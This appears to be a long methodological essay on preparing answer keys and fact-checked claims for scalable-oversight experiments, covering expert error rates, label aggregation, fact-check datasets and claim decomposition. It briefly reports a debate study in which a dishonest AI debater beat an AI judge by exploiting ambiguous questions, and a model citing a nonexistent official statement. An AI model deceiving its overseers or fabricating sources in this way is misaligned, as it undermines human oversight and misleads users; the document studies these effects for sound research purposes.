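The overlap between model errors and disputed labels isn't always large. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) took its answer key from the same generator as its training labels, then had a model from another family relabel the 1,065 test items. The second model agreed with the key on 96.5% of them. Counting a prediction as correct if it matched either labeller raised the encoder's accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%. This suggests that errors peculiar to the generator had little effect on the measured accuracy, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that both labelling models share.

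Questions with doubtful answers can also lower a scheme's measured accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates in which the AI judge had chosen the wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. An adversary will look for ambiguity to exploit, so experimenters can't treat ambiguity in a debate as random noise.

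### Models that outperform their answer keys

A model can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, although researchers often treat that rate as the limit. If each expert has an error rate of $e = 0.1$, an expert scored against a colleague's labels gets 82%, while a perfect scheme gets 90%. Provided that a scheme doesn't share the experts' mistakes, a score of 86% means that its true accuracy is 95%, which is higher than either expert's 90%. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, concludes that human labels are no longer an unquestioned standard where models may match or surpass people.

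There is fairly strong evidence that models now label word senses better than the people who made an older data set. Philippov and colleagues had leading models relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three existing systems on it without changing their design. The systems scored several points higher on test sets that had not been relabelled, which would be hard to explain if the new labels were worse. But with the dictionary's finest sense distinctions, the best model still does significantly worse than the lexicographers on the hard items.

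For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited physicists to review apparent model errors on six benchmarks. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, faulty reference answers or automatic graders that rejected correct answers, and only four to errors by the model. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

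That increase overstates the effect of correcting the key, since the second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. On this benchmark and the three public ones, the physicists also reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges the same problem. Annotation mistakes accounted for 28.6% of one model's apparent errors and 41.9% of another's, but the study does not raise the models' accuracy because nobody had checked the items on which model and key agreed.

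*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a better audit. Without seeing the key's labels, a human ruled on every item where at least one of two AI judges disagreed with the key, plus a sample of items where both agreed with it. The paper also points out that items on which both judges gave the same verdict add nothing to the difference in their accuracy, whatever the correct label is. An experimenter who only wants to know which of two schemes is more accurate can therefore concentrate on the items where their verdicts differ, but each scheme's absolute accuracy depends on all the items.

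Audits of suspicious items are also easy to misreport as estimates of $e$. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong in 23.8% of the checked cases. According to the paper, this figure describes how reliably a flag indicates a wrong key, and the error rate of the whole benchmark could be far lower.

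A flawed answer key can also hide a model's weaknesses, because it is easy to blame the last few failures on the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some simple mathematical word problems.

### Repairing the key

The simplest repair is to ask more experts about each item and take the majority answer. If three independent experts are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five it is 0.9%. Three experts cost three times as much as one, and the benefit is smaller if they share mistakes. For $n$ raters with average error correlation $\rho$, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent raters as:

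$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The ten main AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Recruiting a few human experts from different institutions is probably better than recruiting many from the same one.

**Dawid-Skene.** A majority vote gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each expert's reliability without a key. It starts by treating the majority answers as correct and works out, for each expert, how often they give each verdict when the answer is yes and when it is no. These rates form the expert's confusion matrix. The method then uses the matrices to calculate how probable each answer is for each item, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If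 $T$ is the true answer and $x_j$ is the verdict of expert $j$, the calculation for one item is:

$$P(T=t \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto P(T=t)\prod_{j} P(x_j \mid T=t)$$

Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and calls a claim false, while two others, each right 60% of the time, call it true. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the weight for "true" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and the weight for "false" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. The probability that the claim is false is 0.152/0.170, or 89%, so the method picks "false" even though two of the three experts said "true".

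Each expert must rate enough items to make these estimates reliable, and experts must rate some of the same items. The method also doesn't measure how hard an item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a model that gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD suits sets that mix easy and hard items, but it can't represent an expert who is lenient in only one direction.

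Shared mistakes also distort the formula's result, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities as if their mistakes were independent. Suppose one expert who is right 90% of the time says "false" and two who are right 85% of the time say "true". The formula gives "true" a probability of 78%. But if the third expert always copies the second, there are only two independent opinions, and the correct probability is 39%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label.

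Adjudication lets experts who disagree explain their reasons to each other and revise their verdicts, with someone else ruling on any remaining disputes. A correct minority view can therefore prevail. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares answer keys for detecting factual errors in medical text, and an error noticed by only one annotator could enter the key after adjudication. Individual annotators missed many of the errors in the adjudicated keys. Their precision differed notably depending on whether medical experts or fact-checkers had adjudicated, though the two groups ruled on different samples.

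The discussion takes expert time, and the experts' verdicts are no longer independent afterwards, since a confident speaker may persuade the others of a mistake. The experimenter should therefore record each expert's verdict before the discussion and estimate $e$ from those verdicts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, add that an adjudicator's ruling is just one more expert opinion, and a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way.

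Dropping every item on which experts disagree makes the answer key cleaner with little extra work, but it leaves an easier test. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024), a dermatologist's top three guesses included the reference diagnosis 91.5% of the time when a panel of three agreed unanimously and 61.6% of the time when all three disagreed. The smaller test may also be unrepresentative. When five people rated the same conversation turns for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), they all agreed on only about a quarter of them.

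Dropping the claims that experts dispute may remove the items on which decomposition helps. Suppose judges working alone get 95% of undisputed claims and 60% of disputed claims right, and splitting the claims raises accuracy on the disputed ones to 80% but doesn't change accuracy on the rest. An experimenter who has dropped the disputed claims will find that splitting makes no difference.

But keeping disputed items doesn't guarantee that the experiment will detect a difference either. Elangovan and colleagues used chest X-rays for which the majority verdict of five radiologists served as the key. They compared three other radiologists with several AI models. These are the accuracies for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

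| Radiologists behind the majority verdict | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

The model's weakness is obvious only where the experts agree. If the narrow majorities are wrong 40% of the time, the formula predicts that a 26-point gap will shrink to about five points, as it does in the table. That row has only 50 X-rays, so the close match may be luck. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which avoids discarding items. This approach still requires several experts per item and enough items at each level.

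If seven of ten experts call a claim true, the experimenter can use 0.7 as the answer and penalise the squared distance from it, much as the Brier score does. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) supports metrics of this kind for medical data, where a single label would hide real uncertainty. The method needs many experts per item. When the true share is 0.7, the share among five experts has a standard error of about 0.2, and among twenty it is still 0.1. The method also rewards a scheme for predicting what experts think. If the seven experts are wrong, a scheme that correctly rates the claim as probably false gets a worse score than one that repeats the split. Elangovan and colleagues argue that matching the split doesn't solve the problem they raise either, because a test set full of near-even splits still can't distinguish an expert from someone who guesses.

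### Slips and real disputes

The right repair depends on why the experts disagree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish annotation errors, where someone gives a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people have valid reasons for different labels. They separated the two by having annotators explain each label and then judge whether each explanation supported its label. Adding experts can correct annotation errors but can't settle a disagreement in which people have valid reasons for different labels. In that case $e$ has no clear meaning, because there is no single true answer to compare the key with.

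In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue for treating disagreement as information. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. One factor had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third stressed cultural context, so averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds.

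Three psychiatrists are enough to show that such disputes exist, but too few to show how common they are. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the much larger HealthBench data, which covers 186 physicians, and attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being generally stricter than others. Nearly 82% was specific to the case or otherwise unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that better-written items would remove some disputes, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

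Preserving every disagreement also has practical problems. Some annotators are careless, and an answer key that treats their answers as a point of view keeps their mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) tries to avoid this with a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out noise while keeping systematic differences between groups. The model recovered the right answers better than traditional methods on synthetic data, where the right answers are known by construction. Philippov and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs one defensible label per item, but they also published every lexicographer's choice so that others can score the same items differently. That is a sensible compromise for an experiment on whether a scheme finds the truth, and the disputed items can still test whether the scheme reports a dispute instead of confidently taking one side.

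Rewriting a disputed question can also make it answerable. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related word senses, both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Similarly, experts who disagree about whether crime has doubled may agree about whether the number of offences recorded by the police has doubled. But a claim that experts can check in one official table is too easy for the experiment.

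## Choosing and preparing fact-checked claims

Public datasets hold hundreds of thousands of claims with verdicts. Most of these datasets are meant for training or testing automatic fact-checking systems, so few of the claims are ready to use in an experiment on oversight. Such an experiment needs a judge who doesn't know the answer, experts who have evidence to argue from, and claims that can't be settled by looking at a single official table.

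### Where the verdicts come from

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators take sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, write short claims based on them, and alter many of the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping in a different person. Other annotators, who didn't know which sentence a claim came from, then decided whether Wikipedia supported the claim, refuted it or contained too little information. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of the labelled claims themselves and found four wrong labels.

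FEVER's answer key has an error rate of about 2%, which is very good, but the claims are easy. Annotators were supposed to spend no more than two or three minutes on each, and *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, cites a finding that 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia page. Some labels also depend on FEVER's own annotation guidelines. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is "not enough information". A judge who hasn't read the guidelines would probably answer "false" and be marked wrong. FEVER is most useful for inexpensive trial runs of an experiment.

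*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short statements from PolitiFact, whose journalists rate political claims on six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". People actually argue about these claims. PolitiFact explains each rating in an article with links to its sources, but Thorne and colleagues point out that the explanations were not machine-readable. Wang's experiments therefore used only the wording of each statement and details about the speaker. An experimenter running an oversight test would have to collect the evidence again. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) assembled a newer PolitiFact set of 23,495 claims, which runs to January 2024.

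In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to supply the missing evidence. Their annotators read an article by a fact-checking organisation, broke the journalist's reasoning into questions, answered these from other web pages and gave a verdict. Someone who had not seen the article then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of the claims, and new annotators repeated the work on these. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed. This probably removed many labelling errors, but also some of the hardest claims.

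A more recent set comes from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They selected complex claims from PHEME, a collection of rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split each claim into parts, and three doctoral students labelled the parts using news articles published within two days of the event.

| Dataset | Claims | Source of the verdicts | Possible verdicts | Agreement |
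|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445 | 25 trained annotators | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Fleiss's kappa 0.68, on 7,506 claims with five annotators each |
| LIAR | 12,800 | PolitiFact's journalists | Six levels of truth | One verdict per statement |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 | Annotators using articles by 50 organisations | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Free-marginal kappa 0.62, on 100 claims |
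| Akhter and colleagues | 399 | PHEME for whole claims, three doctoral students for the parts | True, false, unverified | Bennett's S 0.81, on 300 parts |

The last two agreement figures are corrected for chance as if people who guess would use every verdict equally often. For AVeriTeC's four verdicts, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.62 means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong verdicts, each annotator would be wrong on about 16% of claims. The published labels should be more accurate, since the agreement test left out the second check. For the parts of the PHEME claims, an S of 0.81 means agreement of about 87%.

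Scientific and health claims do not necessarily offer firmer answers. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian (2020), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*, applied FEVER's method to real claims about climate change from the internet. Even with help from well-known climate scientists, they found this "no easy task". The set has 1,535 claims with five evidence sentences each. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who compared AVeriTeC with earlier datasets, list Climate-FEVER among those whose claims can depend on missing context and whose evidence may not justify the label. They find neither fault in SciFact, which draws on scientific papers, or in COVID-Fact, which draws on Reddit, but they class the claims in both as synthetic.

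An experimenter who wants claims worth splitting should expect to discard most of a dataset. Akhter and colleagues looked for complex claims, using the number of verbs and sentences as a rough guide. They found only 163 among the 4,086 claims in COVID-Fact, each of which has one source. In MMM-Fact, a 2025 collection of 125,449 claims from many fields, about 5% of the claims they examined qualified.

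Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach for the debate experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They started with CheckCOVID, a set of claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They had GPT-4o screen the claims against six requirements, most of them from Irving and Askell's list, such as having a plausible wrong answer and no stylistic clues to the right answer. After further selection by hand, 121 claims remained.

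### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations choose which claims to check, which makes it hard to compare their verdicts. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "Half True" and "Mostly False" range. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which the overall kappa was 0.52.

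That figure depends on how the researcher matches the two scales. The *Post* gives one to four "Pinocchios", and PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told the journalism institute Poynter (2017) that one Pinocchio could correspond to either "Mostly True" or "Half True".

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations on statements Donald Trump made as president. Their ratings of how false a statement was had a correlation of only 0.45, and the *Post* gave a seemingly random number of Pinocchios to statements PolitiFact had rated half-true. The paper reports almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but this is limited evidence because the *Post*'s database held only false or misleading statements. Just one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true appeared there, but the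 *Post* may never have examined some of the others.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes with claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave the same rating in 521 cases. Lee and colleagues read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
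|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed on a key fact | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson said that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could mean any American.

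Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, with one conflict in 749 claims, but this understates the disagreement that matters for an answer key. If we remove the 57 pairs that were not the same claim and count the 98 differences of category as agreement, 73 of the remaining 692 pairs, or about 11%, still have different ratings. Some of these would match once "False" and "Mostly False" both became "false", so the disagreement in a true-or-false key should be below 11%. But the sites also read each other's work (PolitiFact cited Snopes in at least one of the matched articles), so their agreement is weaker evidence that the key has a low error rate.

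### Turning a rating into true or false

One of Lee and colleagues' pairs shows what preparing a claim involves. Snopes gave a "False" rating to the claim that members of Congress had voted in 2022 to give themselves a 21% pay raise, and PolitiFact rated a shorter version "Mostly False". Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact also considered a 2022 spending bill that increased lawmakers' office budgets.

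A true-or-false answer key turns both ratings into "false" and loses the reason people believed the claim. A judge who finds the office budgets and hesitates has understood the matter better than one who rejects the claim at once, but both get the same score.

The loss is greater in the middle of the scale, where researchers differ on whether to count a mixed rating as true or false. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counted LIAR's half-true statements as true, which made 56% of the set true. According to the label counts in *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023), half-true statements make up between 16% and 21% of LIAR, so counting them as false would have lowered the true share to between 35% and 40%. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counted Snopes's "mixture" rating as false.

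It's safer to leave half-true claims out of the main score and report them separately. "Mostly False" is also doubtful, given what Lim found. The Congress claim is a good candidate mainly because a second organisation called it plainly false.

The claim may also need rewording. PolitiFact's version, "Members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise", doesn't mention the year, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators add such missing context. Replacing "pay raise" with "increase in their salaries" would stop a dishonest expert from winning by counting office budgets as pay, but a table of congressional salaries would then settle the claim. To leave the experts something to argue about, the experimenter could instead keep "pay raise" and tell everyone in advance that "pay" means what members personally receive.

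Some claims make no sense without the reason behind them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks", which readers can check only if they know that manufacturers were said to need a chemical from sharks.

### Balancing the two answers

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false. In Lee and colleagues' data, PolitiFact rated a claim true or mostly true in about 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in about 29%. A judge who knows this can score well by calling every claim false.

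AVeriTeC's test set has 1,000 claims, of which 255 are supported and 620 are refuted. An experimenter can make a balanced set of 510 by using all the supported claims and an equal number of refuted ones. More true claims are hard to find because Schlichtkrull and colleagues already took every supported claim their source offered for the period. If the experimenter keeps all the refuted claims, macro-F1 is a better score than accuracy.

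To balance the Congress claim, the experimenter could pair it with a true claim about public spending. Negating it would be simpler, but Thorne and colleagues found that most of their annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not". If most true items in a test contained "not", judges would soon notice and could use it as a clue. LIAR also includes a count of each speaker's earlier ratings, which an experimenter should hide from the judge for the same reason.

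### Dates and evidence that gives away the verdict

Every claim needs a date, since a statement about unemployment can be true in one year and false in the next. The date also determines which documents the experts may use. AVeriTeC's custom search showed annotators only pages from before the claim. When annotators could not find the claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which can be several days later.

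Annotators could not use the fact-checking article itself as evidence, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in their development set still came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. Google also gets the dates of some pages wrong. For the Congress claim, experimenters would therefore have to remove the PolitiFact and Snopes articles and any news report that repeats either verdict, but they could keep the salary history and the spending bill. Experts also need a rule against telling the judge what a fact-checker decided.

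A fixed collection of documents is easier to clean than the open web. AVeriTeC provides such a collection, with roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes.

Removing the fact-check can remove the only record of the evidence. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how a researcher at the Australian organisation RMIT ABC Fact Check contacts experts, and sometimes the speaker, for evidence. If their replies appear only in the fact-check, the remaining documents may not support the verdict. Someone who hasn't seen the fact-check should therefore try to reach a verdict from those documents, as in AVeriTeC's second check.

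A strict date limit can cause the same problem. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False". An experimenter who used PolitiFact's verdict but only evidence from before 9 April would mark judges wrong for reasonably saying that nobody knew yet. The evidence should extend to the date of the verdict used as the answer key. Judges can see this later evidence because the claim is about the past, whereas forecasters must not see later evidence.

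### Claims without a clear verdict

The DMX claim would have been labelled "unverified" if the experimenter had used Snopes's rating. Unverified claims have no correct answer in a true-or-false test. They made up 31% of the set, and Akhter and colleagues dropped them when testing whole claims. About 70% of the remaining claims are true, so the set would need balancing again.

AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking applies both when sources disagree and when a claim is technically true but leaves out something important. Only 6.3% of the test claims carry this label, and the first systems were very bad at recognising it. Even when given the annotators' own evidence, the baseline had an F1 of 0.15 for this label, compared with 0.74 for refuted claims.

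It is sensible to drop both kinds of unclear claim from a first comparison of two schemes. These claims can form a separate set, on which judges may answer "disputed" or "not enough evidence".

### What the judge already knows

A famous claim doesn't test an oversight scheme if the judge remembers the verdict. Experimenters can check for this by having human judges answer before they get any help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 61% to 63% of the time at that stage, which left plenty of room for improvement.

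Averaging several people's answers gives a stricter test. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, while laypeople read only the headline and opening of each. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. On claims like these, experts may have little advantage over a group of judges.

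AI judges have probably read many of the fact-checks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues split their data by date so that a model whose training data ended before the test period could not have seen the answers. This no longer works, because the test claims end in December 2021 and current models have trained on much later text. Even in 2023, ChatGPT without a search tool predicted verdicts better than the baseline system that could search, with a macro-F1 of 0.39 against 0.23. It correctly accepted a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens but cited an official statement that did not exist.

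*ClaimCheck* found that GPT-4o without evidence was right on 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims. Always answering "refuted" would have been right on 61.0%. The model may still have known something about the claims, because it had four verdicts to choose from and could recognise that a claim was doubtful but be marked wrong for answering "not enough evidence". A better test makes the model choose between true and false on a balanced set without any evidence. Accuracy well above 50% then shows that it can recall or guess some of the answers. For the Congress claim, the experimenter could ask the model about several versions with different wordings and percentages, and drop the item if the model reliably rejects the original.

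Using claims from after a model's training cutoff avoids most of this work, but it requires a steady supply of new fact-checks. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) finds that most fact-checking projects are still operating, though funding has become scarce. It cites a survey of more than 100 fact-checkers in which over a third had cut staff in the previous year.

### Whose standards the verdict reflects

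Critics can object that an experiment with PolitiFact's verdicts only tests whether judges agree with PolitiFact. The Congress claim partly supports this objection, because the choice between "False" and "Mostly False" depended on how much weight the office budgets deserved. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt.

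The usual reply is that fact-checkers publish their sources and reasoning, so anyone can check a verdict. This works for many claims in AVeriTeC, where people who had never seen the fact-checker's article often reached the same verdict from the evidence. Volunteers often agree with the professionals too. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared Twitter's volunteer fact-checkers with users who replied to tweets by citing professional fact-checks. On tweets that both groups had assessed, their majority verdicts matched 80.2% of the time. These figures give me no reason to distrust verdicts at the ends of the scale, but they don't settle what "half true" should mean.

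Published reasoning doesn't show which claims an organisation passed over. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* reports asymmetries in how American fact-checkers select false statements about political elites. According to Markowitz and colleagues, FactCheck.org typically stops checking once a claim appears to be true. The true claims in such archives are therefore mostly ones that sounded doubtful enough to investigate. They make good test items because a judge can't tell they are true from their plausibility, but a scheme's accuracy may be different on the claims people usually meet.

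## What splitting a claim into parts does to the verdict

Many claims that fact-checkers investigate combine several facts. An obvious way to apply factored evaluation to such a claim is to check each fact separately. In most tests of this approach, language models split the text, judge each part against evidence and combine the verdicts. This sometimes works better than judging the claim whole and sometimes much worse.

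### From one claim to five verdicts

Take this claim about an invented city: "Because Mayor Hall cut the police budget by 10% in 2019, burglaries in Eastbrook had doubled by 2023, and it now has more of them than any other city in the region."

The first step is to split the claim. The second, which researchers call decontextualisation, is to reword each part so that a judge who sees nothing else can understand it. The third is to look for evidence on each part.

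| | First split | Reworded to stand alone | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mayor Hall cut the budget | Mayor Hall cut Eastbrook's police budget in 2019 | Council records |
| B | The cut was 10% | The 2019 cut to Eastbrook's police budget was 10% | City accounts |
| C | Burglaries doubled | Burglaries in Eastbrook doubled between 2019 and 2023 | Police statistics |
| D | It has more than any other city | Eastbrook had more burglaries in 2023 than any other city in its region | Regional crime tables |
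| E | The cut was the reason | The 2019 cut to Eastbrook's police budget caused the rise in burglaries there | Comparisons with similar cities |

In the fourth step, a judge (a "verifier" in papers on the subject) decides whether the evidence supports each part. Finally, a rule combines the five verdicts into one.

The first two steps can already spoil the result. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) give the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. One of its parts reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Their program detects the missing name and restores it.

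Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a model had judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after splitting it. Some splits left out context or used vague references, some broke simple facts into too many pieces, and some changed the meaning. One text described the Arctic Ocean as surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia. The split produced three parts, each suggesting that a single continent surrounds the ocean. Another text falsely said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank, and the splitter turned this into the true statement that they had not.

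Such errors may matter little if the splitter is good. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reviewed 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average.

### When every part must pass

The usual rule accepts a claim only if every part passes, as in Ought's film-review experiment. Suppose the judge is right about each part with probability $p$, independently of the other parts, and the claim has $n$ parts. Then:

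$$P(\text{accept a true claim}) = p^n$$

$$P(\text{reject a claim with one false part}) = 1-(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}$$

With five parts and $p = 0.9$, the rule accepts a true claim 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. It accepts a claim with one false part only if the judge wrongly passes that part and also passes the other four. This happens 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6% of the time, so the rule rejects about 93% of such claims.

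| Parts | Accepts a true claim | Rejects a claim with one false part | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 93% | 76% |
| 10 | 35% | 96% | 65% |

Compared with a judge who gets 90% of whole claims right, the five-part rule cuts the share of false claims accepted from 10% to under 7% but raises the share of true claims rejected from 10% to 41%. That trade suits an overseer who, like Ought, worries more about accepting false claims. But on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the rule would score 14 percentage points lower than judging claims whole. To match the whole-claim score, the judge would have to get about 96% of the parts right, so splitting improves accuracy on such a test only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole.

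The 59% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If the judge rejects both C and D because a search missed the police statistics, those two errors cause the rule to reject only one true claim. In the extreme case, where errors on true parts always fall on the same claims, the rule still accepts 90% of true claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the rule on claims with two to four parts and found almost no change in GPT-4's performance. Either the parts were easier to judge than the whole claims, or the errors overlapped. Results for smaller models built for fact-checking were mixed, and the paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, because it multiplies the cost by two to four.

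### Softer rules

An experimenter can make the rule less strict by allowing some parts to fail. With the same five parts and the same 90% judge, the results are:

| Rule | Accepts a true claim | Rejects a claim with one false part |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts must pass | 59% | 93% |
| At least four must pass | 92% | 31% |
| At least three must pass | 99% | 5% |
| All five must pass, with three judges voting on each | 87% | 98% |

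Accepting a claim when most of its parts are judged true is a poor rule, because the parts are different facts, and a claim with one false part is false even if the other four are true. Voting makes sense when several judges answer the same question, as in the last row. That is the only change in the table that reduces both kinds of error, but it requires 15 judgments per claim and judges who don't tend to make the same mistakes.

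Many systems give each part a score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores. If four parts score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the minimum is 0.2, the harmonic mean 0.53, the geometric mean 0.67 and the ordinary mean 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, only the minimum rejects the claim. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean because a single mistake by the judge can get a claim rejected under the minimum. But one low score affects the harmonic mean less as the number of parts increases. If 19 of a text's 20 parts score 0.9, the last part can score as low as 0.06 and the text still passes.

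The same rule can therefore lower accuracy on true claims and raise it on others. Hu and colleagues tested it on ClaimDecomp, a set of PolitiFact claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Given whole claims, the model accepted 65% of those that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. When each claim was split into about four parts, it accepted 35%. The reported averages imply that its rejection rate for the other claims rose from 51% to 81%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, stayed at about 58%.

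Splitting had the opposite effect on FELM, a set of longer answers written by ChatGPT. The judge was MiniCheck's own fact-checking model, and the same method produced nearly nine parts per answer. With splitting, the judge accepted 81% of correct answers, up from 38%, but rejected only 32% of incorrect ones, down from about 75%. Its F1 rose from 48% to 68%, which Hu and colleagues count as a significant improvement, but its balanced accuracy fell slightly. Experiments on splitting should report both error rates, because F1 can rise even when the judge accepts many more incorrect answers.

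### Giving each part its own evidence

A judge who is checking part C needs the police statistics, not the council's minutes. Akhter and colleagues tested how much this matters on PHEMEPlus, which adds news articles to the PHEME rumours. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, each claim with the material in the table below and asked it to judge the claim true or false. "Matching evidence" means the few sentences that annotators picked out for each part.

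| What the model received with the claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no parts | 0.564 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated after each part | 0.587 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, matching evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, all the evidence repeated after each part | 0.581 |
| Parts without verdicts, matching evidence | 0.549 |

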